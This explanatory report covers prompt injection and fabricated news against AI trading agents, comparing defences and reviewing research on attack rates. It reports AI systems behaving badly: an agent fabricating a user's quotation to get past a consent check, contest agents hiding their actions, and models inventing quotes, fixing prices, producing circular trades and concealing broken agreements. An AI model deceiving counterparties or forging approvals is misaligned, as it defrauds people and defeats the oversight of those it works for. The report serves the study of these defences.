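Developers can train models to discount instructions that appear in outside text. They show the model examples of planted orders and reward it for continuing with the user's task. The agent can still read anything and use all its tools, and resistant models in the contest did not appear less capable. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of difficult science questions and found a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (−0.31). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Training therefore seems to matter more than general ability. These comparisons are between different companies' models, though, so they don't show how the training affects a given model's capability.

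Filters and probes look for planted instructions before the model acts on them. A filter that searches for known phrases is weak because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, as David C points out. Probes that look for more general signs did much better in the Shade tests, though not in all of them. They made no difference to Fable 5.1's two failures when it operated a computer screen. Anthropic's prompt injection results count the attacks that got through but don't give a false-positive rate, which is how often the probes flagged genuine messages. A false positive could make a trading agent miss a real report of a factory fire because the report quoted someone giving an instruction.

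Anthropic measured how often the classifiers pass requests to older models. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, they sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to Claude Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of runs involving tool use or computer screens. These classifiers protect against kinds of misuse other than prompt injection, but they show that a defence can leave customers with a different model from the one they chose.

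A stronger approach keeps outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. David C cites a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. In a simple version for the Larkmoor agent, one model would read the posts but have no access to the brokerage account. It could pass on only the answers to fixed questions, such as the company's name, the type of event and its severity. A second component, which never saw the posts, would apply the owner's rules to those answers and place any order. A planted instruction to empty the account would not reach the second component because there would be no field for it.

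This design makes an agent less flexible. If a post mentioned something important that the form had no field for, such as a lawsuit over the factory's land, the deciding component would not receive that information. A free-text field would solve that problem, but instructions could then reach the component again. Neither the public contests nor Anthropic's tests measured how many useful tasks an agent can no longer do under such a design. Dziemian and colleagues still recommend it alongside training, because the same attacks worked on so many models.

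Limiting an agent's permissions reduces what a planted instruction can achieve, even if the model obeys it. David C endorses a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads strangers' emails should therefore have access only to tools a stranger could use. Ordinary software should enforce the limit, since a model that can follow a planted instruction could also ignore a written rule.

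This rule would have protected the Grok wallet, because a stranger on X had no right to spend from it. But it would also prevent a trading agent from doing its job, because strangers write much of the news it reads and have no right to sell the owner's shares. An owner who wants automatic trades on public news has to relax the rule, and can reduce the danger by letting the agent trade but not withdraw money. An attacker could then cause a bad trade but couldn't simply take the balance.

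Human approval puts a person between the agent's decision and its effect, as Interactive Brokers does with its review tab. The main drawback is delay, because news quickly loses its value for trading. Approval protects an owner only if the owner sees the real order. In most of the contest's scenarios, agents were required to hide what they had done, and they did so thousands of times, so an agent's own summary of a proposed trade is poor evidence of what it is about to do.

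The approval must also come from the person. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case where a deletion required the user's explicit consent and the agent made up a quotation from the user. Such workarounds occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. A broker can guard against them by accepting approval only through a button the agent cannot press.

Auto mode replaces some human approvals with a classifier that checks whether an action looks dangerous. With auto mode on, all 1,100 attacks in the browser test failed against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against Fable 5. But if an owner has told an agent to trade on bad news, its sale of 1,000 shares may not look dangerous.

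The separated design also stops helping here. Suppose the Larkmoor agent uses this design when the false report of the factory fire arrives. The reading model correctly fills in the form with Larkmoor as the company, a fire as the event and the loss of the only factory as the severity. No sentence from the post reaches the deciding component, so it cannot receive instructions from the post. But it still applies the owner's rule about serious bad news and sells the shares.

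## Tests of AI agents with fabricated news

Researchers have given agents fabricated news in simulated markets to find out how often they act on false reports. In October 2026 Wang and Saxena published results from about 10,000 test decisions on 15 US stocks. In their main test, false reports changed the agent's decision 62% of the time and injected orders changed it 14% of the time.

### False reports and injected orders compared

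Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The agent follows price trends, holds one position at a time and makes each decision with a single request to the model. The researchers first recorded what it decided about each stock from real market data and ordinary news. They then added a planted text, r, and asked again. The attack succeeded if

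π(m, x + r) ≠ π(m, x)

The attack success rate is the share of runs in which this happened. The comparison covers only the action and the number of shares, not small differences in the price levels for closing a position later.

The researchers tried each of 25 false reports and 20 injected orders ten times on every stock, for a total of 3,750 runs with false reports and 3,000 with orders. Two of the false reports changed the agent's decision every time. In 150 runs with no planted text, the agent always repeated its original decision, so random variation can't explain the changes. The share of runs in which the decision changed ranged from 34% to 87% depending on the stock. All of these runs used market data from the same trading day, and the results might differ on another day.

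The low rate for injected orders is partly due to the agent's design. A quarter of the orders tried to misuse software tools that this agent doesn't have, and excluding them raises the rate from 14% to 16%. The orders were also fixed texts in a familiar style. In the Shade tests of coding agents, an attacker that learned from its results succeeded far more often, so prompt injection can succeed more than 14% of the time. The false reports were also fixed texts, written without feedback from the agent.

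Any change to the agent's decision counted as a success, even buying 200 shares instead of 300, but 95% of the successful runs changed the action itself, for example from hold to sell. In a second set of 990 runs, which used reports of particular invented events, 543 decisions changed, and 474 of those (87%) changed in the direction the report would have justified if true. In most of the other 69, bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase.

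The attack success rate can also miss harm. When the agent already owned a stock, it planned to sell whether or not it saw a false report, so the rate was 0%. The experiment therefore reveals little about an agent like Larkmoor's, which would otherwise have kept its shares.

Any extra text might affect a language model's answer, and the control runs did not include a harmless added report to test for this. However, false reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions on average, which suggests that the content mattered, including which company a report named.

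Wang and Saxena surrounded a false report with up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed the decision in all 60 runs. However, those headlines concerned the wider economy, and none contradicted the report. The researchers left the more useful test, in which genuine reporting contradicts the false claim, to future work.

The owner's settings made more difference. In a smaller test on five stocks, false reports changed 70% of decisions when the agent had an aggressive trading style, 55% with a medium style and 28% with a conservative one. The test did not measure how many worthwhile trades on genuine news the conservative agent would have missed.

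### Results for other models

Wang and Saxena chose a small model because trading news loses its value quickly and an ordinary investor wants each decision to cost almost nothing. But brokers' customers can connect more capable models, so the researchers repeated parts of the experiment on five others. They used false reports that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so the rates for these five models can't be compared with the 62%.

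| Model | Five selected reports, labelled | Twelve selected reports, labelled | The same twelve, blended in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not tested | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 0% | 46% |

In the "labelled" format, the false report followed the ordinary news, under a marker identifying it as adversarial. The main test also used this format, and the agent still acted on most of the reports. In the "blended in" format, the report appeared as an ordinary headline at the start of the feed, which is closer to what a real agent would see.

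Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled report but changed its decision in 46% of runs when the same reports appeared without a label and in a different position in the feed. Because both changed together, the test can't separate their effects. Whichever change caused the difference, a safety test that labels its fake news can make a susceptible model look immune.

On average, false reports changed a similar share of GPT-4o's and GPT-5's decisions, but the two models had different weaknesses. GPT-4o detected false reports that conflicted with the market data it was given. Nothing in that data contradicted reports of invented events, which changed 93% of its decisions. Invented events changed only 43% of GPT-5's decisions, but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on the other kinds of report. The GPT-5 test was small, with five reports, five stocks and three repetitions. GPT-5's answers also vary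 between runs, so the researchers used the majority answer from three runs as its normal decision. Some of its 45% average may be ordinary variation.

Neither Wang and Saxena nor the earlier studies of trading agents tested any of the models leading in December 2026. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 concern planted instructions, not fabricated news. Newer models could do better if they look for a second source before trading, which the agent in these tests could not do.

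### One agent, a team or a debate

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, each of which queries a language model separately. Wang and Saxena compared three such systems with a single agent, using GPT-4o-mini, eight stocks and five false reports.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed | Compared with the team's own normal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 31% |
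| Three analysts, then aggregator, then trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 74% | 84% |

The first column of results compares each team with what the single agent would normally have done. A team might look safe by that standard simply because it traded less, so the researchers also compared each team with its own decisions on ordinary news. The debating team looked worse in this second comparison, and the other teams' results barely changed.

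In the team with an aggregator, three analysts studied the company's finances, its price patterns and the tone of the news. The aggregator compared their findings and passed a cautious summary to the trader, which usually declined to act on the false claim. In the debate, the analysts exchanged views for two rounds and ended up repeating the claim to one another. The trader then saw three analysts who seemed to agree, but their agreement added no independent evidence.

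The 9% is the best result for any defence in the study, but all three analysts read the same feed, so the aggregator had no outside confirmation that the event was false. The researchers also didn't test whether the team would still act on a genuine report of a dramatic event, so a team that dismissed all such reports would also score well.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found that the safest arrangement depends on the model and on which way the attacker wants it to trade. They tested Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days from January to March 2026. A market analyst, a social media analyst and a news analyst advised on each decision, and the attacker replaced a tenth of the news analyst's articles with false ones. An attack counted as successful only if the system made the trade the attacker wanted on a day when it would otherwise have done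 something else.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, sell | GPT-4.1, buy | Qwen3, sell | Qwen3, buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others', then one agent decides | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Analysts work in sequence | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent reads all the reports and decides | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

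With GPT-4.1, voting gave the best protection against false reports that favoured selling and the worst against those that favoured buying. A single misled analyst is outvoted if the other two agree on something else. But on 44.6% of the days when an attack could have produced a purchase, at least one of the other two already wanted to buy, so the misled analyst's vote made a majority. When the researchers corrupted two of the three analysts, the success rate of attacks that favoured buying rose to 68.7% in most of their tests.

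The last row is the closest match to Wang and Saxena's aggregator, yet the attack success rate there reached 66.7% with Alibaba's Qwen3. That figure comes from only 45 cases, because Qwen3 would usually have bought anyway. Still, the results as a whole give little reason to expect an aggregator to hold the attack success rate to 9% with other models and other news.

Na and colleagues also compared the teams with a single agent. With GPT-4.1, attacks meant to cause a purchase succeeded 70% of the time against the single agent and 29% to 48% of the time against the teams. These figures combine false news with injected orders and attacks that rewrote an agent's own instructions, so they don't measure how much a team helps against false news alone.

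A third comparison measured lost returns instead of changed decisions. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed GPT-4o-mini agents a steady stream of false, negative social media posts about one stock. These posts made up 15% to 75% of what the social media analyst read.

- A single agent's return for the month fell by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points.
- A team with one coordinator lost 0.6 to 4.4 points.
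- A team with two coordinators lost 0.3 to 2.4 points.

The one-coordinator team's return rose slightly when the false posts were randomly positive or negative. These results come from a single stock in November 2021. GPT-4o-mini came out years later, so its training data may have included how that stock performed. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by using only market data from after their models' training.

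### What the attacker is allowed to do

The studies disagree partly because they give the attacker different powers. Wang and Saxena's attacker can only post in public, but their tests put the post straight into the agent's input, so they don't show how often a stranger's post would reach an agent through a real feed. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that they also insert posts directly, and they measure only what happens after the posts arrive.

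The attacker in Na and colleagues' study controlled a fixed share of the articles. Against a full team of analysts, researchers, traders and a risk manager, false articles succeeded 21.8% of the time when the attacker wanted the team to sell and 19.1% when the attacker wanted it to buy. These rates are much lower than 62%, but the team also read nine genuine articles for every false one, and an attack counted only if it produced the trade the attacker chose. Raising the share of false articles to 80% increased the success rate for buying to only 30.6%. An attacker who could insert orders into the input of the risk manager, which made the final decision, succeeded more than 95% of the time. That attacker needed access to the inside of the system, which someone who can only publish news does not have.

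The attacker in *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has more power than Wang and Saxena's. It can change the agent's instructions as well as its news, and it learns from the agent's earlier decisions. It changed 26.67% of decisions over 60 trading days of Bitcoin data, equivalent to 16 days, which is a lower success rate than Wang and Saxena's attacker had. The two studies used different agents, markets and texts, so these percentages don't show which agent is safer. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price history to compare with the news, their attacker's success rate fell to 18.33%, or 11 days.

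*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) studies an attacker who can alter genuine headlines, such as a dishonest editor or an intruder between the publisher and the trading program. The attacker changes headlines about one company on one day. One kind of edit stops the software from recognising the company, and the other adds a negative claim that only the software receives. People who read the altered headlines see nothing wrong, so an owner who checked one before approving a trade would see an apparently genuine story.

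*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) includes the attacker with the most control over the news. For a month, this attacker replaces the news and social media posts about selected stocks with coordinated, invented stories. An agent that compared the news with social media would find that they agreed. It could find reason to doubt the stories only in the real prices, which the attacker does not change.

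### Lost returns and the attacker's profit

A changed decision doesn't always cost the owner money, so several studies also simulated the agent's returns. Such studies predate trading agents. In 2022, IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* described tests of stock-prediction models that read Twitter. A simulated $10,000 portfolio fell to $7,000 over two years of ordinary trading and to $3,800 when the models also read slightly altered copies of real tweets. The models came from universities, and the researchers doubted that anyone traded with them directly.

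Rizvani and colleagues reported that altering a single day's headlines could reduce a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The system combined a price forecast with a language model's score for the tone of the news. In a 14-month simulation, it traded ten large US stocks and earned 19.2% without an attack. The researchers then repeated the simulation thousands of times, altering the headlines for a different stock or day each time.

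The 17.7-point loss is the worst result and covers the whole 14 months. It would have left the owner with a return of about 1.5%. The average loss was 3.7 points for one kind of edit and 3.2 for the other. One changed trade can have such a large effect because it alters how much money is available for every later trade. The effect is partly luck, and in the best case for the owner, the attack raised the return by 4.6 points.

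Those results come from FinBERT, a language model specialised in finance. With GPT-5 in its place, an attack moved the return by about 2 points on average, up or down. With OpenAI's o3, the return moved less, by 0.5 to 0.7 points. A short text-cleaning program blocked one kind of edit every time, but it would not stop an ordinary false sentence. In a survey of 27 people who work in financial technology, 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a bad trade.

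Yan and colleagues had AI agents trade on a replay of US share prices from one October, with $5,000 in each account. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fabricated stories, a difference of about $317 between genuine and fabricated news. Genuine news also doubled the agent's largest temporary loss, so reading news made it riskier even without an attack. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with the fabricated stories. The researchers call this result close to normal, but they report no figure for the same agent without an attack. One month is also too short to separate the effect of the stories from chance.

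In Wang and Saxena's own simulation, the attacker used false reports to control what the agent traded, but whether the owner gained or lost money depended on the market. They gave the agent $10,000 plus $10,000 of borrowed money and had it trade six stocks for two months. A typical false report led it to place orders worth about $16,000. A steady supply of false good news left the owner $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one of the stocks rose sharply. False bad news cost the owner $309 on average.

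Other studies also found a weak link between changed decisions and lost money. Na and colleagues found that false news on a single day raised the final value of a $100,000 account by an average of $4. A sustained campaign lowered returns by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on how the agents worked together. Liu and colleagues' attack reduced the Bitcoin agent's return from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three older methods of writing false news changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%.

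None of these studies measured what the attacker earned. In a replay of historical prices, the agents' orders don't move the market, so an attacker has no price change to trade on. Nobody knows how many agents would have to read the same false report before their orders moved a real share price enough to cover the attacker's costs.

### A false page among the search results

Unlike the simpler trading agents, an agent that can search the web can defend itself by looking for other sources. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether agents do this. They built four simulated webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, all about invented people, companies and events, so that no model could answer from memory. They asked 587 questions, ten times each, with and without one false article at the top of the first set of search results.

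| Model | Correct answers without the false article | Correct answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The true articles were still available, and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page requests, but they used few of these rounds. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 requests per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers, so an owner couldn't have relied on their stated confidence as a warning.

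People who used the same search system answered 98% of the questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions could be answered from the evidence. However, the group was small and saw only one of the four webs. The researchers had also told participants that the world was artificial, which may have made them more careful.

The false article had the best possible position, and Shah and Ozgur don't claim that one further down would do as much harm. They also gave the models only basic instructions. Newer models, or agents told to find two independent sources, might do better. But the experiment shows that access to better evidence isn't enough if the agent stops after finding a plausible answer.

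### Forecasters that count articles

Forecasting programs read news and estimate the probability of an event, which makes them useful for trading on prediction markets. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested three such programs on 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. The programs searched a collection of 17.4 million news articles, to which the researchers had added false ones. Unlike most tests of trading agents, this one included the search step, which retrieved 84% of the false articles.

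One false article per question moved 56% of the eligible forecasts from below 50% to above it. Five articles moved 74% and ten moved 89%. In one case, five false articles raised the estimated chance that the football club Nice would win the French league from 25% to 85%.

When the researchers added five balanced articles instead of false ones, 30% of the same program's eligible forecasts still crossed the line in that direction. Across the three programs, the share ranged from 17% to 32%. The false content therefore accounts for about 44 percentage points of the 74%.

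The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Five false articles raised the most accurate program's average score from 0.18 to 0.37. Only 15% of the events happened, so someone who answered "15%" to every question would have scored 0.13, better than this program did even before the attack. The prediction markets scored 0.07. All three programs ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading models have, so the results may overstate how easily false articles would shift a stronger program's forecasts.

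Stricter selection of articles made the problem slightly worse. The most accurate program kept only the articles it rated most relevant, and it rated the false ones higher than genuine news because they were written for the question. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of 10 for a less selective program. The effect was the same whether the false articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site.

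Lu and Zhang tried three defences. The first accepted only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in the collection. It blocked all false articles from unknown sites, but failed when the articles carried the name of an accepted publisher, because the program could not verify the name. The second looked for statistical signs of machine-written text. It removed every false article at a false-positive rate of 5%, but 69% got through after the researchers changed how they generated the articles.

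The third defence made a separate forecast from each article and took the middle value. It improved accuracy on genuine news. With one false article, it reduced the share of forecasts that changed to 18%, not far above the 12% that changed by chance. With five false articles, 52% changed. The middle value is reliable only while most of the articles are genuine, and the program could not detect that the same person had written all five.

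## AI agents as authors of false reports

People wrote the false reports in the court cases, and researchers supplied the ones in the tests of trading agents. An AI agent could also write false reports. Suppose an investor gives an agent a brokerage account and a social media account, and tells it only to make money from Larkmoor's shares. The agent might study pump sales and trade on what it learns, but it might also discover that its own posts move the price.

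### Who decides to deceive

A short seller who has decided to lie can use a language model to draft the report of the factory fire, while still planning the fraud and placing the trades personally. An owner could go further and order an agent to deceive other traders, leaving it to choose the story. Or the owner could ask only for profit, and the agent could arrive at deception by itself. Only in this last case does no person intend to deceive other traders.

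People already use AI to plant false material in the news. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that operators in Iran had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles on well-known news sites under the names of invented journalists (Edelson, 2026, *OpenAI Revealed*, on the Israeli site ynet). The aim was propaganda rather than profit, but a program that treated those sites as reliable would have accepted the articles too.

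An agent won't necessarily refuse to take part in a fraud. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures in leading models working as agents, one of which is assisting with fraud. It is harder to establish whether an agent would turn to deception without being prompted.

### A trader that learned to post

The closest experiment is in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025). Byrd put two programs in a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders. One learned to trade by trial and error and could post to a social media feed. The other read the feed and traded on its tone.

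The first program used reinforcement learning, meaning that it tried actions, received a numerical reward for each and gradually favoured those that earned more. Its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it took in its holdings and the orders waiting in the market and produced two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell, within a limit of 1,000 shares held or owed. The other set a tone, from −1 for extremely negative to 1 for extremely positive. A small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, then wrote a post about the stock in that tone.

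The reader was much simpler. About once a minute it took a random sample of recent posts, most of which a language model had written in advance as commentary on the real orders. A classifier labelled each post positive, neutral or negative and attached a confidence between 0 and 1. The reader added up the confidences for each label:

h(l) = sum of c(p) over all posts p with label l

Here c(p) is the confidence for post p, and the label l with the highest total decided the trade. If the sample held one positive post with confidence 0.9 and two negative posts with confidences 0.6 and 0.5, negative would win by 1.1 to 0.9, and the reader would bet on a falling price. The reader never checked whether a post was true or who had written it, and it didn't learn from its losses.

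Byrd ran 180 trials in which the learning trader could not post and 180 in which its posts entered the reader's feed. The trader's average profit rose about 50%, from $533 without posts to $803 with them, and it did better with seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that the trader had learned to set the tone of its posts so that the reader traded in its favour. Its only goal was the reward, and it had no instructions to influence the reader and no information about what its two numbers meant.

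The 50% figure is less reliable than it looks. Byrd measured it on the same hour of trading that the program had trained on. In earlier trials without the reader, the program earned more than $500 on average in its training hour but only about $20 in a later period it hadn't trained on. Results also varied widely between trials, and Byrd reports no test of statistical significance. If the trials are treated as independent, the $270 improvement is about 1.4 standard errors, based on the published averages and spreads, which is below the usual threshold of about 2.

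The source of the trader's extra profit is also unclear. The reader's average loss grew only from about $17 to about $20, an increase equal to roughly 1% of that profit. The rest came from trades against the replayed orders, whose original owners could not react, or from chance.

The trader controlled only the tone of its posts, and it learned to slant them. The language model invented facts without direction from the trader, including a sale of 10,000 Apple shares that never took place. The trader could therefore profit from a fabrication that no part of the system had chosen to make. A search of its records for a decision to lie would find only the tone setting, a number between −1 and 1.

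Byrd had found something similar in 2022, when a reinforcement learner discovered spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to give a false impression of supply or demand. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Such investors resemble the programs that followed the market down after the Associated Press tweet, but a speculator could mislead them by moving prices, without publishing anything.

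### Rewarding whatever persuades

Byrd's trader could choose only a tone. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained the language models themselves, rewarding them for winning an audience's approval. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, each based on a real source, such as a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

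GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose which of two texts they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could indicate which parts of a text had worked. GPT-4o then compared new texts with their sources and flagged false claims. The table gives the share of texts GPT-4o flagged before and after the second version.

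| Texts with false claims | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's posts became more popular while false ones became less common. Persuasiveness and falsehood therefore don't always rise together, but they did in most of the comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

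Some of the false claims were made up. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, while the news article reported at least 78. Other changes only slanted the text. After the first version of the training, the pitch for the watch case praised its "high-quality materials", and campaign statements contained more populist attacks on opponents.

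A post that changes one number in a true story is harder to catch than a post about an invented fire, because other sources will confirm that the real event took place. But El and Zou didn't study trading, and their models were far weaker than those available in late 2026. The models' reward also came from other language models, although people agreed with it to some extent. In a test of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

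### Lies in simulated businesses

Tests of stronger models usually involve no training on the task. Researchers give an agent a business to run and watch what it does. In Vending-Bench 2, which the testing company Andon Labs created, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results from this test.

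Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 told a supplier it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such quote. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also fabricated competitors' quotes. It recognised that fixing prices could violate US antitrust law but later moved towards a similar arrangement.

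Not every model behaves like this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and found none of the lies about refunds that Andon Labs had seen before. The deception returned within weeks with Fable 5. Bad behavior didn't reliably improve performance. Opus 4.8 did perform worse than its worse-behaved predecessors, but Fable 5 also underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence, despite behaving worse than Opus 4.8.

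An agent that sends a false quote to one supplier is inventing a fact, but it does so privately to get a lower price. To affect a trading program, an agent would have to publish its invention where the program could read it. The vending tests show that a profit goal can be enough to make some models state falsehoods, but not that those models would choose to deceive the public.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of such statements. The study covers 2,583 emails between rival agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test in which usually four agents compete for the same customers. The agents were instructed to run a profitable business but were neither encouraged nor forbidden to deceive. A language model classified each email, and ordinary software checked the emails' factual claims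 against the simulation's records.

Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of those, or roughly one in twelve of all emails, contained false factual claims. All 20 simulations included misaligned emails, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, although some models sent very few emails. More profitable models were no more likely to send misaligned emails.

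Most of the false claims were about the sender's own past actions, such as a payment it had supposedly made. These events had not happened, but it is much less clear that the claims were lies. Li and colleagues examined summaries of the agents' reasoning before 131 of the emails with false claims and found no confirmed intention to deceive. When they used two other models as judges, they found a handful of cases. The summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so the true number could be higher. In another 69 emails that had seemed harmless, the summaries showed that the sender knew it was misrepresenting something.

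The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day, so missing information does not fully explain the false claims. An agent that falsely reports a factory fire through the same carelessness could do as much damage as one that lies.

The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were also 1.65 times as high if the other agent had sent one among its previous five emails. Li and colleagues don't claim that the earlier emails caused the later ones, but the pattern is concerning where many agents write for each other, because one false statement may bring more in reply.

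*CoffeeBench* (2026) describes a different kind of falsehood. Six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, and under pressure to meet performance targets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades to inflate revenue or profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part, so whether the trades went ahead depended on which model Astra was trading with. The sales in such a circle do take place, so the model would be distorting the accounts rather than inventing an entry. But the accounts would mislead any program that treated the revenue as a sign of demand, and programs already read companies' published accounts.

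### Markets under stress

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) sets out the view of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. According to the committee, advanced trading models might find weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies and exploit them in ways that set off or amplify price movements. The models might also learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely.

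The reasoning applies to Larkmoor on a small scale. A trader who can predict a fall from $60 to $50 and a recovery can earn up to $10 a share in each direction, but nothing if the price stays at $60. If a program is rewarded only for profit and one of its actions tends to come before turbulent days, training will favour that action.

The Bank was describing a possible future and cited no model that had behaved this way. It noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use, and it didn't name false reports as the means of causing stress. Byrd's simulation offers a possible link between false reports and market stress, because it gave a profit-seeking program control over what other traders read. The Bank did warn that models could start manipulating markets without their human manager intending or knowing about it, which is what Byrd believes happened in the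 simulation.

A year later the Bank told members of parliament that it was testing the risks of AI through simulations, and rejected their criticism that it was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding, in which many traders make the same trade at once. The evidence on herding is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a simulation in which agents with similar instructions behaved alike. Independent judgement may not help much when the agents all rely on the same false post. Wang and Saxena point out that publishing a post costs the same however many agents read it.

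### Crude markets and honesty training

The simplest objection is that simulated markets are crude. Byrd's reader trusted every post equally and could not learn. Byrd suggested using an adaptive reader instead, which might start to ignore the feed once manipulation passed a certain level. Real markets also include people who call the company to check a report. The human fraudsters mostly earned little because they lacked capital or mistimed their trades, and an agent would face the same obstacles.

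This is a good reason to distrust the size of Byrd's result, but a weaker reason to dismiss the mechanism. Programs that turn the tone of a text into a trade existed long before Byrd simulated one. The trading agents Wang and Saxena tested were much more sophisticated readers than Byrd's, and false reports still changed most of their decisions. An agent that writes false reports can also make many more attempts than a person, and it doesn't need to understand why one worked.

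Developers also train their models not to deceive, and there is evidence that this has some effect. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers could advertise poor goods as good ones. Demand was so high that bad ratings didn't reduce their sales. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time, but the AI sellers cheated less often. Penalties may help too. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents paid heavy fines for trading without the required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. The result shows that Fable 5, which had bluffed suppliers in the vending test, could follow enforced rules, though breaking these rules didn't involve lying.

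Developers' own tests can be more reassuring than a competitive simulation. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its findings about the invented quotes, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 had also broken 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and had kept one of these breaches from its partner for a week. Both results can be true because Anthropic's standard audits and a year of competition for profit put a model in very different situations, and the competition is closer to what a trading agent would face.

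A model might treat a simulation as a game in which bluffing is fair, yet behave honestly when real people could suffer. The instructions can encourage this. In one test of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions warned the agents that underperformers would face shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises the company's work. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies, according to TechFeed, that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from a real business. A model that bluffs in tests may also bluff in real work if it mistakes that work for a test.

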